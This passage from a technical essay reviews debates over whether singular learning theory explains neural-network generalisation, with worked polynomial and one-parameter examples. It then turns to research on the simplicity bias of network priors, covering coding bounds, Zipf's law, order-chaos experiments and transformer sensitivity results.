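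The third result is about new data. The free energy is the learner's total log loss from predicting the labels in sequence, so the expected loss on the next example is the amount by which the free energy grows. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n per example,

expected excess log loss after n examples ≈ λ / n

For λ = 500 and 10,000 examples, the excess loss λ/n is 0.05 nats. A regular model with a million parameters would have λ = 500,000, and the formula would give 50 nats. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats, so the formula doesn't apply yet at that sample size. For guess and check, the excess is (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the loss varies between draws from the posterior.

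The theorems assume exact Bayesian learning and independent sampling. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, and the prior must be above zero near the best settings. K must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A condition called relatively finite variance limits how much a setting's excess loss can fluctuate from example to example, relative to its average. n must also grow while the machine stays fixed, and the formulas don't show how large n must be.

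### Skalse's argument

Before Skalse wrote *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, two introductions to SLT had encouraged people to expect it to explain generalisation. Jesse Hoogland's post "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" used a chain of double arrows to link complex singularities to fewer parameters, then to simpler functions, and then to better generalisation. Liam Carroll titled his introduction "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Skalse attacks the step from few effective parameters to simple functions.

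He sets the argument out in four steps:

1. To understand how a learning machine generalises, we have to understand its inductive bias.
2. For a Bayesian machine with parameters, two things determine the inductive bias: the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map.
3. SLT abstracts away from both.
4. So SLT cannot explain generalisation.

The third step is the weak one as he words it, because λ depends on the map. In the comments, Skalse gives a version of the argument that avoids this problem. If even one machine meets every assumption of SLT and still generalises badly from a small sample, then meeting those assumptions cannot be the reason why any other machine generalises well from a small sample. Neural networks must have some further property that explains why they do, and that property is what we wanted to identify.

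The restriction to small samples is essential. With enough data almost any reasonable learner will do well, and Skalse cites a classical theorem to that effect. If a binary classifier picks the function with the lowest training error from a function space of VC dimension d, then a number of examples of the order of d/ε² is enough to bring it, with high probability, within ε of the best function in the space. He therefore sees nothing mysterious in generalisation from unlimited data. A commenter protested that such bounds are far too loose for real networks, and Skalse replied that he meant only the case where the data have washed out the inductive bias. On his view, the puzzle is that a network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits, when a polynomial with as many coefficients should fail. (Another commenter doubted the contrast, because polynomial regression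 often improves too as one adds terms beyond the number needed to fit the data.)

Skalse's best-known sentence, about sleight of hand, describes the average-case theorems of Haussler and colleagues better than Watanabe's. Watanabe's λ/n result fixes one true distribution q and averages over samples from it, so it belongs with the bounds that hold for each truth. If the machine's prior gives the true function very little weight, the theorem still holds, but with a larger λ or a larger constant. The charge is still right in one respect, because we can't tell from the theorem whether λ is small for the problems we care about.

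### The polynomial example

To show that a bad machine exists, Skalse describes one that learns polynomials of degree four from 15 parameters. In the current text of the post its map is

f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the only data point, (1,1). Skalse says that the constant is intuitively the best guess, but that x⁴ has the lowest RLCT, because the parameters can move in more directions around it without changing the function.

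The first version of the post had the terms reversed, with θ1 as the constant and the product of five parameters in front of x⁴. A commenter pointed out that the constant solution then has 14 local degrees of freedom and "by far" the lowest RLCT, the opposite of what Skalse wanted. Skalse agreed and swapped the parameters.

Neither of them worked out λ, but it is easy to derive from the structure of the map. Assume the labels are the polynomial's values plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size, and the inputs take at least five different values, so that enough data will identify the polynomial. K then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the λ's of the separate parts add up, and so do the values of m - 1.

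- If a coefficient is a product of k parameters and its true value is zero, its part has λ = 1/2 and m = k. The third row of the table above is the case k = 2.
- If its true value is not zero, its part has λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Five coefficients therefore give λ = 5/2 for every polynomial that the machine can compute. Only m differs:

| Version of the map | True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
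| First (constant term is θ1) | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| First | x⁴ | 5/2 | 7 |
| Current (x⁴ term is θ1) | 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| Current | x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

The commenter was right that the first version favours the constant, and Skalse is right that the current one favours x⁴, but λ has nothing to do with either preference. Counting free directions misled them both. When θ1 = 1 and the other 14 parameters are zero, changing any one of those 14 alone leaves x⁴ unchanged, but changing θ2 and θ3 together adds a cubic term.

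A difference in m is still a real bias. If each parameter in the current version is uniform between -2 and 2, the prior mass on polynomials whose coefficients all lie within 0.001 of those of x⁴ is about 120 times the mass within 0.001 of the constant 1. At a tolerance of one millionth, the ratio is about 790. The single data point hardly changes these ratios, since both functions fit it.

If every input is (1,1), and not just the one drawn, even this difference disappears from Watanabe's formula. The loss then depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. That sum always changes with θ1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution.

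### A machine that does what Skalse wanted

A simpler machine makes his point through λ itself. It has one parameter θ, uniform between -1 and 1:

f(x) = (1 - θ³)·x⁴

The data point is (0,0), which every setting fits. Future inputs will include values other than 0.

If the true function is x⁴, θ = 0 is correct. The error in the coefficient is θ³, so K is proportional to θ⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the true function is zero, θ = 1 is correct. The coefficient there changes about three times as fast as θ, so K is proportional to (1 - θ)² near that point and λ = 1/2. The coefficient is within 0.001 of its value for x⁴ when θ is within 0.1 of zero, a region that holds 10% of the prior mass. It is within 0.001 of its value for the zero function only when θ exceeds 0.99967, a region that holds 0.017%. The prior mass around x⁴ is therefore about 600 times as large.

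If the map is instead f(x) = θ³·x⁴, both functions are still available, but the two values of λ are swapped and the factor of 600 favours zero. After the data point (0,0), the first machine's average prediction at x = 1 is 1, and the second machine's is 0. Watanabe's theorems hold for both machines. If zero is usually the right answer, the second machine generalises well from one example and the first does not, and no theorem that holds for both can explain that difference.

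Given the map and the truth, SLT does predict how quickly each machine in the example learns. The excess loss falls as 1/(2n) in the unfavourable case and as 1/(6n) in the favourable one. In both cases it goes to zero with enough data, as Skalse said it would.

### What the defenders conceded and what they did not

In a comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet distinguishes between two questions, how a model with surplus parameters can generalise and why neural networks in particular do. He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first, because older formulas added a penalty of ½ log n for every parameter, whereas SLT replaces the total coefficient D/2 with λ, which can be far smaller. He says it is still unresolved whether the limit of unlimited data is appropriate in practice, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether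 relatively finite variance holds in the cases of interest.

To explain why neural networks generalise, a theory has to say something specific about them. The only such results in SLT that Murfet could name were calculations of λ for networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), and forthcoming work by Aoyagi on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded however many layers are added. He said these results were far from resolving the question. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to his post recommending Murfet's comment.

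They still differed on how much the theory achieves. Murfet thought SLT replaces a vague question with the definite one of why networks trained on natural data have a low best loss, a low λ and a low ν. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly gets much closer to an answer. He also found surplus parameters less puzzling in themselves, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior weight to every computable model anyway.

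Another commenter agreed that the sentence about the implicit prior accurately describes what SLT says, but denied that this makes the result empty. The commenter compared SLT to the law that light takes the locally fastest path through a medium, which is substantive even though the fastest path depends on the medium and need not be the simplest. SLT likewise makes predictions relative to a given loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters), and experiments sometimes confirm them. The analogy is fair but limited. A physicist who knows the law still cannot predict the light's path without knowing the medium, and Skalse was asking about the loss landscape, which corresponds to the medium.

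*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* disputed the third step (his surname is usually spelled Forré). The learning coefficient depends jointly on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so SLT does not abstract away from the map. The unusual behaviour in the polynomial example itself comes from an unusual map. Foré concluded that SLT does have a result about generalisation, the λ/n result, but that deep learning researchers are interested in something else, such as networks trained by SGD on limited data.

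He is right about the map, but he is right about the prior only in a narrow sense. Suppose we make the prior density of the machine f(x) = (1 - θ³)·x⁴ a million times lower wherever θ is within 0.1 of zero. The quartic's λ is still 1/6, because the density near θ = 0 is low but not zero. But the preference between the functions reverses if we compare the prior mass within a given distance of each one's coefficient. The zero function now has more mass around it than x⁴ at every distance from 0.001 down to about 0.000000015. It would take quadrillions of noisy examples to resolve the coefficient finely enough for x⁴ to regain the lead. The prior influences the free energy through the constant-size terms that the asymptotic formula omits.

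Another commenter in the thread defended that omission, warning against reading a low λ as "this solution occupies a large region", since the total volume of a region affects only the constant term. On this reading, λ measures how many bits it takes to get from a nearly correct setting to a slightly better one. That is a correct account of the theorem, but it makes learning from few examples harder to explain. When n is small, log n is small too, and the constant terms can easily outweigh λ log n.

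### Local symmetries

Carroll thought that the polynomial example was pathological and that λ and Kolmogorov complexity are reasonably well correlated in practice. He cited his own small experiment, in which the posterior put more weight on a solution that used one node than on a solution that used two. Another commenter suggested that the polynomial machine is unusual because its symmetries are nearly the same at every parameter setting, since a product like θ2θ3 keeps its value when one factor grows and the other shrinks in proportion. This is consistent with the calculation above, where λ was 5/2 for every polynomial. Neural networks have additional symmetries that exist only at some parameter settings, and simple functions seem to have more of them.

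The commenter's example is a ReLU network with a single input, whose output graph is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces rotate until they lie on one line, the joint between them no longer affects the function and can slide freely until it reaches the next joint. Simplifying the function has therefore made one of the network's parameters irrelevant.

A network with one hidden unit gives a numerical example. Let f(x) = a · max(0, x - b), with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, a uniform between -1 and 1, and b, the position of the bend, uniform between 0 and 0.5. If the true function has a bend, say with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, both parameters need to be right and λ = 1. If the true function is flat, only a needs to be right and λ = 1/2. With Gaussian noise of unit size, the flat function has about 50 times as much prior mass within an excess loss of one millionth as the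 bent one. In this example, the simpler function also has the lower λ, as Hoogland's chain of arrows requires.

Skalse said that the link between simple functions and local symmetries is probably real for neural networks, but that it depends entirely on how the functions are parameterised, so it is a fact about the parameter-function map, which SLT does not supply. He took the same view of a related argument that a wide network finds many redundant solutions when it learns from data generated by a narrower one. This argument relies on an assumption about where the data come from.

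The defender of local symmetries also argued that Skalse's complaint applies equally to Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. But changing the universal computer changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the fixed length of a translator program, which matters less as data accumulate. No such bound applies to λ. Changing the map from θ³·x⁴ to (1 - θ³)·x⁴ raises the penalty for learning the zero function from (1/6) log n to (1/2) log n, and that gap grows without limit as n increases.

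The second move was to guess that most architectural details are irrelevant. Physicists find that very different materials behave alike near a critical point because only their symmetries matter there, and learning machines might fall into a few broad classes in the same way. Skalse doubted this because fully connected and convolutional networks generalise noticeably differently. If the guess were correct, the reversal just described would occur only in artificial maps. No one in the thread offered a proof or a test of the guess.

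### How far the limit can be trusted

SLT is attractive partly because it suggests that the posterior concentrates around a small number of highly singular points, which researchers could then examine one by one. Skalse thinks this idea depends too heavily on the loss being analytic and on unlimited data. His counterexample has two parameters and the loss min(|x|, |y|). The settings with zero loss form a cross, as they do for the analytic loss x²y², and the most singular point is the centre.

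A calculation supports his claim. If both parameters are uniform between -1 and 1, the central square with sides of 0.2 covers 1% of the area. Under the loss x²y², this square contains about 42% of the posterior after a million examples and 69% after a trillion. Under min(|x|, |y|), it contains about 10%, however many examples there are. The analytic case is also less comforting than the theorem suggests, because the posterior concentrates at the centre so slowly.

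ReLU networks do not have analytic losses, but Skalse considers this a minor problem by itself because analytic functions can closely approximate ReLU units. He also sets aside the objection that SGD is not Bayesian.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a deeper difficulty, which is that singularities are unstable. A small change to the loss function generally destroys them, just as a small change to a polynomial generally makes it no longer a polynomial. According to the post, it makes sense to read measured values of λ as facts about the geometry of singularities only for some highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic models, and for models with very few parameters (around 20).

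The one-parameter machine shows this instability when its map is changed to f(x) = (1 - θ³ - 0.001θ)·x⁴. Close enough to θ = 0, the linear term dominates the cubic one, so λ for the quartic jumps from 1/6 to 1/2, the same as for the zero function. Judged by λ, the machine no longer has a bias towards the quartic. But 9.7% of the prior still lies within 0.001 of the quartic's coefficient, about 290 times as much as lies within 0.001 of zero. The true λ can be detected only at tolerances below a few hundred-thousandths, which would take hundreds of millions of examples to reach if the noise has unit size.

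This example can support either side. The exact λ may be irrelevant to what a machine does with realistic amounts of data, but measuring V(ε) at a realistic tolerance would still reveal the bias, and an estimate of λ over that range would be near 1/6. The commenter with the light analogy expected this, saying that samples are large enough in practice for approximate singularities to show. Another participant, who works on SLT, considered the usefulness of the limit an empirical question. The free energy formula had done surprisingly well with few examples in a toy model, but whether it would do so for large language models was unknown.

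*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the measurements but disputes how people interpret them. It compares SLT to the harmonic oscillator, the idealised spring that physicists use as a first model of almost anything that vibrates. Many systems behave like a harmonic oscillator in some limit, but that limit does not always hold. Similarly, finding an interesting quantity of this kind in a network does not show that a singularity explains it.

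### Generalisation and description length after 2023

Murfet conceded that the publicity for SLT had misled people. He had met some people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed the theory had already explained why neural networks generalise. He thought it was valuable for now in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training, and Skalse agreed that it could be useful there.

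The larger claim persists. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents singular learning theory (SLT) as a way to understand and predict generalisation by relating data to the internal structure of models. A published summary of it goes further and credits SLT with using degeneracy in the loss landscape (the directions in which parameters can move without affecting the loss) to explain why networks generalise. But by Murfet's own division of the problem, degeneracy explains only how a network can generalise. Explaining why networks do generalise would mean showing that the degenerate solutions are the ones that real data require.

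Description length may connect SLT to Occam's razor. The term λ log n is roughly the length of a message that specifies a parameter setting as precisely as n examples warrant, so regions of low λ have short descriptions. Bushnaq's 2025 derivation applies the same idea at a fixed tolerance, with -log2 of a region's volume in place of the program length used in Solomonoff induction. This makes the resemblance between SLT and Occam's razor precise, but the descriptions are in the machine's own language, and in the language of (1 - θ³)·x⁴ the quartic has a shorter description than the zero function.

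A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* had already argued that if the map from parameters to functions has a short description, so does any function that occupies a large share of parameter space, since we can specify it by giving the map and then narrowing down the region. So a simple machine cannot put much of its prior on a very complicated function. (The quartic is consistent with this, since x⁴ is a simple function.) But a simple function can still occupy a tiny region, and then the machine will be slow to learn it. Polynomial machines also have simple maps, so the argument applies to them as much as to neural networks. The commenter suggested that if networks are better learners, it must be because they give tiny regions to fewer of the simple functions that turn out to be useful.

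## The view that the architecture carries the prior

The argument that a machine with a simple map cannot give much of its prior to a very complicated function is an informal version of a theorem, on which Valle Pérez and colleagues built their explanation of generalisation. In their view, a network's architecture gives simple functions exponentially more parameter volume than complicated ones. They also expect most real problems to have structured, and so fairly simple, solutions. Together, these claims would explain why networks generalise at all.

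### The coding bound

The theorem limits the share of parameter settings that can map to a function with no short description. Suppose there are finitely many settings, all equally likely, and let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f. The proof uses the machine to construct a description of f.

1. A short program can apply the parameter-function map to every setting and count how many settings compute each function. This gives the whole induced prior P. (The running time would be absurd, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.)
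2. The program can then turn the prior into a code. A standard recipe gives each function a codeword of -log2 P(f) bits, rounded up, so likelier functions get shorter codewords.
3. The program and the codeword together are a complete description of f, so K(f) cannot exceed their combined length.

If b stands for the length of the program plus a small constant, then K(f) ≤ -log2 P(f) + b, or

P(f) ≤ 2^(-K(f) + b)

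In the 27-setting unit, the codeword for "always 0" is 2 bits long, the codeword for "always 1" is 3 bits long, and the codewords for the other eleven functions are 5 bits long each. The bound is at least 1 whenever K(f) is no larger than b, so it is informative only for functions much more complex than the map itself.

No program can compute K(f) for every function. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore use a version from Dingle, Camargo and Louis, who had tested it on maps as different as RNA folding and option pricing:

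P(f) ≤ 2^(-a·K̃(f) + b)

K̃ is a computable substitute for K, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. To get K̃ for a function of seven bits, Valle Pérez and colleagues list its 128 outputs in a fixed order and apply a Lempel-Ziv measure. Like a file compressor, this measure counts the patterns that have not occurred earlier in the string, so it is low for a string of zeros and high for a string of coin tosses. They also tried the size of the smallest Boolean expression for f and two measures of how easily the output changes when the input does. All these measures correlate with probability, but they differ on some kinds of regularity.

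### Drawing networks at random

The bound limits how biased a map can be towards complex functions, but it does not prove that the map is biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested for bias experimentally. They took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, drew up to 10 billion parameter settings at random, and counted how often each function appeared.

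There are 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits, about 3.4 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, the chance of drawing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be below one in 10^18. Yet some functions came up repeatedly, and all of these had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the distribution of the parameters made very little difference.

When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the results closely fitted Zipf's law, under which the function of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. Here the law gives P = 1/(88.7·r), with no adjustable parameters. They inferred that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, because 10 billion draws can cover at most ten. Under this law, about 110 million functions have a probability above one in 10 billion. Together they hold only 22% of the prior, and the rest lies on functions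 that are each expected less than once in 10 billion draws.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) found similar tails in a fully connected network and in perceptrons, which are single threshold units. A function has low entropy if nearly all its outputs are the same. The bias persisted among functions of equal entropy, where it again followed Lempel-Ziv complexity. A tendency towards lopsided outputs, which would favour functions such as "always 0", therefore does not fully explain the bias.

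Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a larger network, with four convolutional layers. They drew its parameters at random many times and recorded how the network labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each time. Lempel-Ziv complexity is not practical for such inputs, so they measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. Labellings with a low ratio were again more probable.

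### Why nearby inputs tend to get the same label

Some of this bias comes from the individual threshold units. Suppose a unit has seven inputs, each -1 or 1, no offset, and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. If two inputs differ in one bit, the correlation between their weighted sums is 1 - 2/7, or 0.71. Two Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so flipping the bit changes the label in about 25% of random units. For a function picked uniformly from all 2^128 functions on seven bits, the figure is 50%.

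In a very wide network without offsets, each hidden layer changes the correlation between two inputs. ReLU layers push it towards 1. Two inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 0.71, which rises to 0.92 after ten ReLU layers, and flipping that bit changes the final label in only 13% of random networks. Layers whose units output only -1 or 1 push the correlation towards 0. After ten of these it is about 0.01, and the flip changes the label in about half of random networks, as it would for a random function.

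Random ReLU networks tend to give neighbouring inputs the same label. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved in 2018 that, for wide random ReLU networks with many layers, the average number of bit flips needed to reach the nearest input with the opposite label grows with the length of the input. Other deep networks can have almost no such preference.

### From order to chaos

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* acknowledges that nobody could change the simplicity bias much in the early experiments, so some other property of the networks might have caused their good generalisation. The version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025 overcame this limitation by using tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from -1 to 1.

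The researchers drew the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w. If the weights are small, tanh units operate on the nearly straight middle of their curve. If they are large, the units behave like switches, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Physicists call these two regimes ordered and chaotic. The test network had seven binary inputs and ten layers of width 40, and σ_w ranged from 1 to 8. Over a hundred million random draws at each value, the simplicity bias weakened as σ_w rose. With ReLU units, the bias barely changed. One would expect this because multiplying every weight of a ReLU network without offsets by the same positive number rescales the output but never changes its sign.

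They then trained tanh networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted these perfectly, and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts. On simple target functions, the σ_w = 8 networks made significantly more errors. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. Networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

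The networks with σ_w = 8 were still strongly biased towards simplicity. The study estimates that their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Each would still appear only about once in 30 trillion draws, so the estimate must be an extrapolation. This bias was too weak to outweigh the far greater number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so a prior proportional to 2^(-K) gives every level of complexity about the same total weight.

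A small departure from this balance has a large effect. Suppose there are 2^K functions at each whole-number complexity K from 0 to 128, and each function has weight proportional to 2^(-αK). If α is 1, half the prior lies on functions with complexity 64 or less. If α is 0.9, only 1.2% does.

The researchers also capped the complexity of the functions a learner could return, this time with 100 training examples. The unbiased learner's error grew steadily as they raised the cap above the target's complexity. The error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed, because it rarely returned the complex functions the higher cap allowed. In 10,000 samples, the researchers found no solutions above a complexity of about 70 for σ_w = 1, and none below about 70 for σ_w = 8.

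The results on image data were similar. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images (handwritten digits) or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images generalised worse as σ_w or the number of layers increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks.

This experiment is the best evidence that the induced prior affects generalisation, since the researchers changed the prior by using larger initial weights and the errors changed as predicted. Larger initial weights also change how SGD moves, so the errors alone cannot separate the prior's effect from SGD's. But a Bayesian calculation from the prior and the data, without any training, approximately reproduced the spread of complexities in the trained networks.

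### Zipf's law and what it costs

Mingard (2025), who was also first author on the order-chaos study, argues in his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks*, that the priors of neural networks universally follow Zipf's law and that such a prior is necessary for efficient learning.

If the true function is f, the total excess log loss is at most -log2 P(f) bits. The table shows how this bound depends on the exponent when P(f) is proportional to a power of the function's rank among the 2^128 functions of seven bits.

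| Rank of the true function | rank^(-0.5) | rank^(-0.9) | rank^(-1), Zipf | rank^(-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 16.1 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 2^20, about a million | 75.0 | 34.1 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
| 2^64 | 97.0 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 128.7 |
| 2^128 | 129.0 | 131.3 | 134.5 | 256.7 |

Giving each of the 128 labels a probability of one half takes 128 bits, whatever the true function is. Under a law flatter than Zipf's, even the most probable functions take many bits. Under a much steeper law, a function halfway down the list (on a log scale) takes more than 128. Under Zipf's law, the number of bits is within 6.5 of the logarithm of the rank for every function. Exponents slightly above or below 1 do nearly as well for many ranks, so whether Zipf's law is necessary depends on how strictly one defines efficient learning.

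A Zipfian prior may be necessary for good learning, but it cannot be sufficient, because Zipf's law does not determine which functions have the high ranks. If we shuffled the functions at random among the ranks, the law would still hold exactly, but the machine would learn quickly only when the true function happened to be one of the few arbitrary functions with high ranks.

### An upper limit that any simple machine meets

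The coding bound faces the same objection as its informal version. It allows a simple function to have a tiny share of the prior, and it holds for polynomial machines as well as for neural networks.

A lookup table is an extreme case. For functions of seven bits, it has 128 on-off parameters, one for the answer to each possible input. Exactly one setting of the parameters produces each function, so every function has the same prior mass, 2^-128. The map from parameters to functions is simple and the bound holds, but the table learns nothing about inputs it has not seen. Adding 1,000 parameters that do nothing would make the map highly redundant without changing any function's prior mass.

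A machine can be strongly biased and still favour the wrong simple functions. If we add a final step to the 27-setting unit that reverses its answer whenever exactly one input is 1, the twelve settings that computed "always 0" now compute XOR, and no setting computes "always 0", "always 1" or NOR. The extra step needs only a few more bits of description. In a large network, a final step that reverses the answer whenever the input contains an odd number of 1s makes "always 0" exchange probabilities with parity, the function that outputs 1 for exactly those inputs. The list of probabilities, and any Zipf's law in it, stays the same.

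Dingle and colleagues also derived statistical lower limits, which imply that randomly drawn functions usually have probabilities close to the upper limit. This does not answer the objection, because a simple function with a tiny probability is hardly ever drawn.

This part of the objection holds against the theorem but not against the experiments. Functions like "always 0" make up large shares of random draws from actual networks, but would not for the twisted machine. The coding bound therefore cannot explain what is special about neural networks. An explanation would have to identify which simple functions have almost no volume in a given architecture, and show that real problems seldom need them.

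Mingard's thesis gives a partial answer for fully connected networks with discrete weights. He proves that these networks correspond one to one with Boolean expressions in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". The induced prior exponentially favours functions whose shortest expression of this form is short. A function that copies the first of seven bits needs one condition of one term. Majority, which outputs 1 if most of the bits are 1, needs 35 conditions of four terms each. Parity needs 64 conditions of seven terms each, so it gets very little volume in this kind of network, even though it is simple enough for a short program to compute by counting.

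### Transformers and the first bit

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, leave different functions with little volume. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues study this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) using a function's sensitivity at a given string of bits, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity at every string. Copying the first bit, which they call FIRST, has sensitivity 1 at every string. Majority has sensitivity 0 except where the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

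An attention layer in a transformer takes a weighted average over all positions in the input. If the parameters stay within fixed limits, each of N positions gets a weight on the order of 1/N, so flipping one bit changes the output less and less as the input grows. Transformers also have layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their spread and so can magnify a small difference. This offsets the shrinking effect of a flipped bit only if the spread is tiny, which Kövér and colleagues prove occurs in a vanishingly small part of parameter space.

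For a transformer with L layers and D numbers per position, they show that, with probability 1 over random parameters, at least

N^((D - 1)/(2L) - 5)

strings have a sensitivity of zero once N is large enough. (The output must also clear zero by a fixed margin to count as an answer.) Parity and FIRST have no strings of zero sensitivity, so almost every setting of the parameters fails to compute them on long enough inputs. Majority has exponentially many such strings, and the theorem does not rule it out. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it has a positive share of the volume.

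FIRST is about as simple as a function can be, so it is a clear case of what the objection describes. It is also one of the favoured functions in Mingard's discrete networks, so the two architectures treat it in opposite ways.

Kövér and colleagues created 500 random transformers for each of four ways of drawing the initial weights, and measured their sensitivity on strings of length 100. The vast majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near zero, whereas a function picked uniformly at random would have an average sensitivity of 50. They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of the same length. Every model learned FIRST and majority perfectly, but models trained on parity never reached the right sensitivities.

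The success on FIRST does not contradict the theorem, because 100 bits can be too short for it to apply. With six layers and D = 512, within the range the researchers sampled, the minimum number of zero-sensitivity strings given by the formula exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 310. The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation lacks the small constant that prevents division by zero, but the transformers in the experiments had it. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with the constant, every non-constant function, including majority, fails on long enough inputs. Limits of this kind therefore cannot explain why training succeeded on two functions and failed on the third. The measured bias towards low sensitivity at length 100 is more relevant to practice.

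Other recent work suggests that a simplicity bias can be too strong. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers favour simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that an earlier 2026 study found this bias so extreme that transformers fail to learn the true function from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

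### Networks compared with programs

Bushnaq asks more broadly how closely a uniform prior over a network's parameters resembles a uniform prior over programs with limited time and memory. He splits this question into two conjectures.

The first claim is that a learner using programs predicts nearly as well as any setting of the network's parameters. Its extra loss would be at most the number of bits needed to pick out that setting's region of parameter space, plus the length of a program that runs the architecture, plus small terms for rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. As in the coding bound, the idea is that a function has a short program if it takes few bits to specify in the network's parameters.

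The second conjecture is the converse, that a learner using the network would predict nearly as well as any program, with an extra loss of at most the program's length plus a fixed overhead for running programs on the network. If this were true of an architecture, it would supply the lower limit that the coding bound lacks, and no useful short program could have a share of the prior far below what its length warrants.

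Bushnaq thinks this is generally false. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with a parameter-function map, including polynomials, and many such families cannot simulate a general-purpose computer. He doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. Recurrent networks, and transformers that write out intermediate steps, can simulate a computer, and he originally thought this would be enough.

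He tried to prove it for such transformers. Short programs owe their large share to unused bits that can take any value, but it is hard to make a transformer's unused parameters as free to vary. Each version of his proof multiplied the program's length by some factor above 1. If the factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program could require 2,000 bits, and unlike a fixed overhead, this excess grows with the program's length. He leaves open whether a cleverer construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

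Kövér and colleagues' results do not settle this, because Bushnaq has a different kind of transformer in mind. Their transformers process the whole string in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

Researchers can also get closer to a prior over programs without relying on the architecture alone. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that preferring small weights is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. In that case, much of the bias towards simplicity comes from this preference rather than from the architecture. The paper also describes other work from 2026 in which researchers use the ability of transformers to simulate any computer to choose a prior weighted by program length.

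### What "implicit in the architecture" leaves out

The order-chaos experiment is evidence that the induced prior matters, but it also shows that the architecture alone does not determine that prior. The abstract of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* attributes the prior to the architecture. But the two tanh networks had the same layers, connections and units, and therefore the same parameter-function map, and differed only in σ_w, the spread of the random weights. Whoever sets up the training run chooses that spread, and so partly determines the induced prior. The choice matters a great deal for deep tanh networks but hardly at all for the ReLU networks in these experiments, so attributing the prior to the architecture is a reasonable shorthand for the ReLU networks.

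The activation function, the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, is part of the map, though it is easy to overlook when comparing architectures by their layout. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* credits Teney and colleagues with showing in 2024 that the choice of activation function can strengthen or weaken the simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* reports that in 2025 researchers designed activation functions that make networks favour complex functions. A simplicity bias is therefore a property of the networks people commonly use, not of layered networks in general. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the bias to common parameterisations and the usual methods of initialisation and training.

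The number of parameters seems to matter much less. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected that adding parameters would change P(f) little once a network can express all the functions in question. Depth can matter more, since extra layers further weaken the bias in the chaotic regime.

Training can add to the bias too. In Mingard's discrete networks, weight decay acts as a penalty on the length of the Boolean expression and significantly improves generalisation. SGD may contribute preferences that no distribution over initial weights contains. The order-chaos study proposes the simplicity bias as an explanation for why networks with so many parameters generalise at all. It treats why some of them generalise better than others as a separate question, and proposes feature learning, the process by which a network develops useful internal representations during training, as part of the explanation.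 It suggests that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

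## The view that the prior is the analyst's choice

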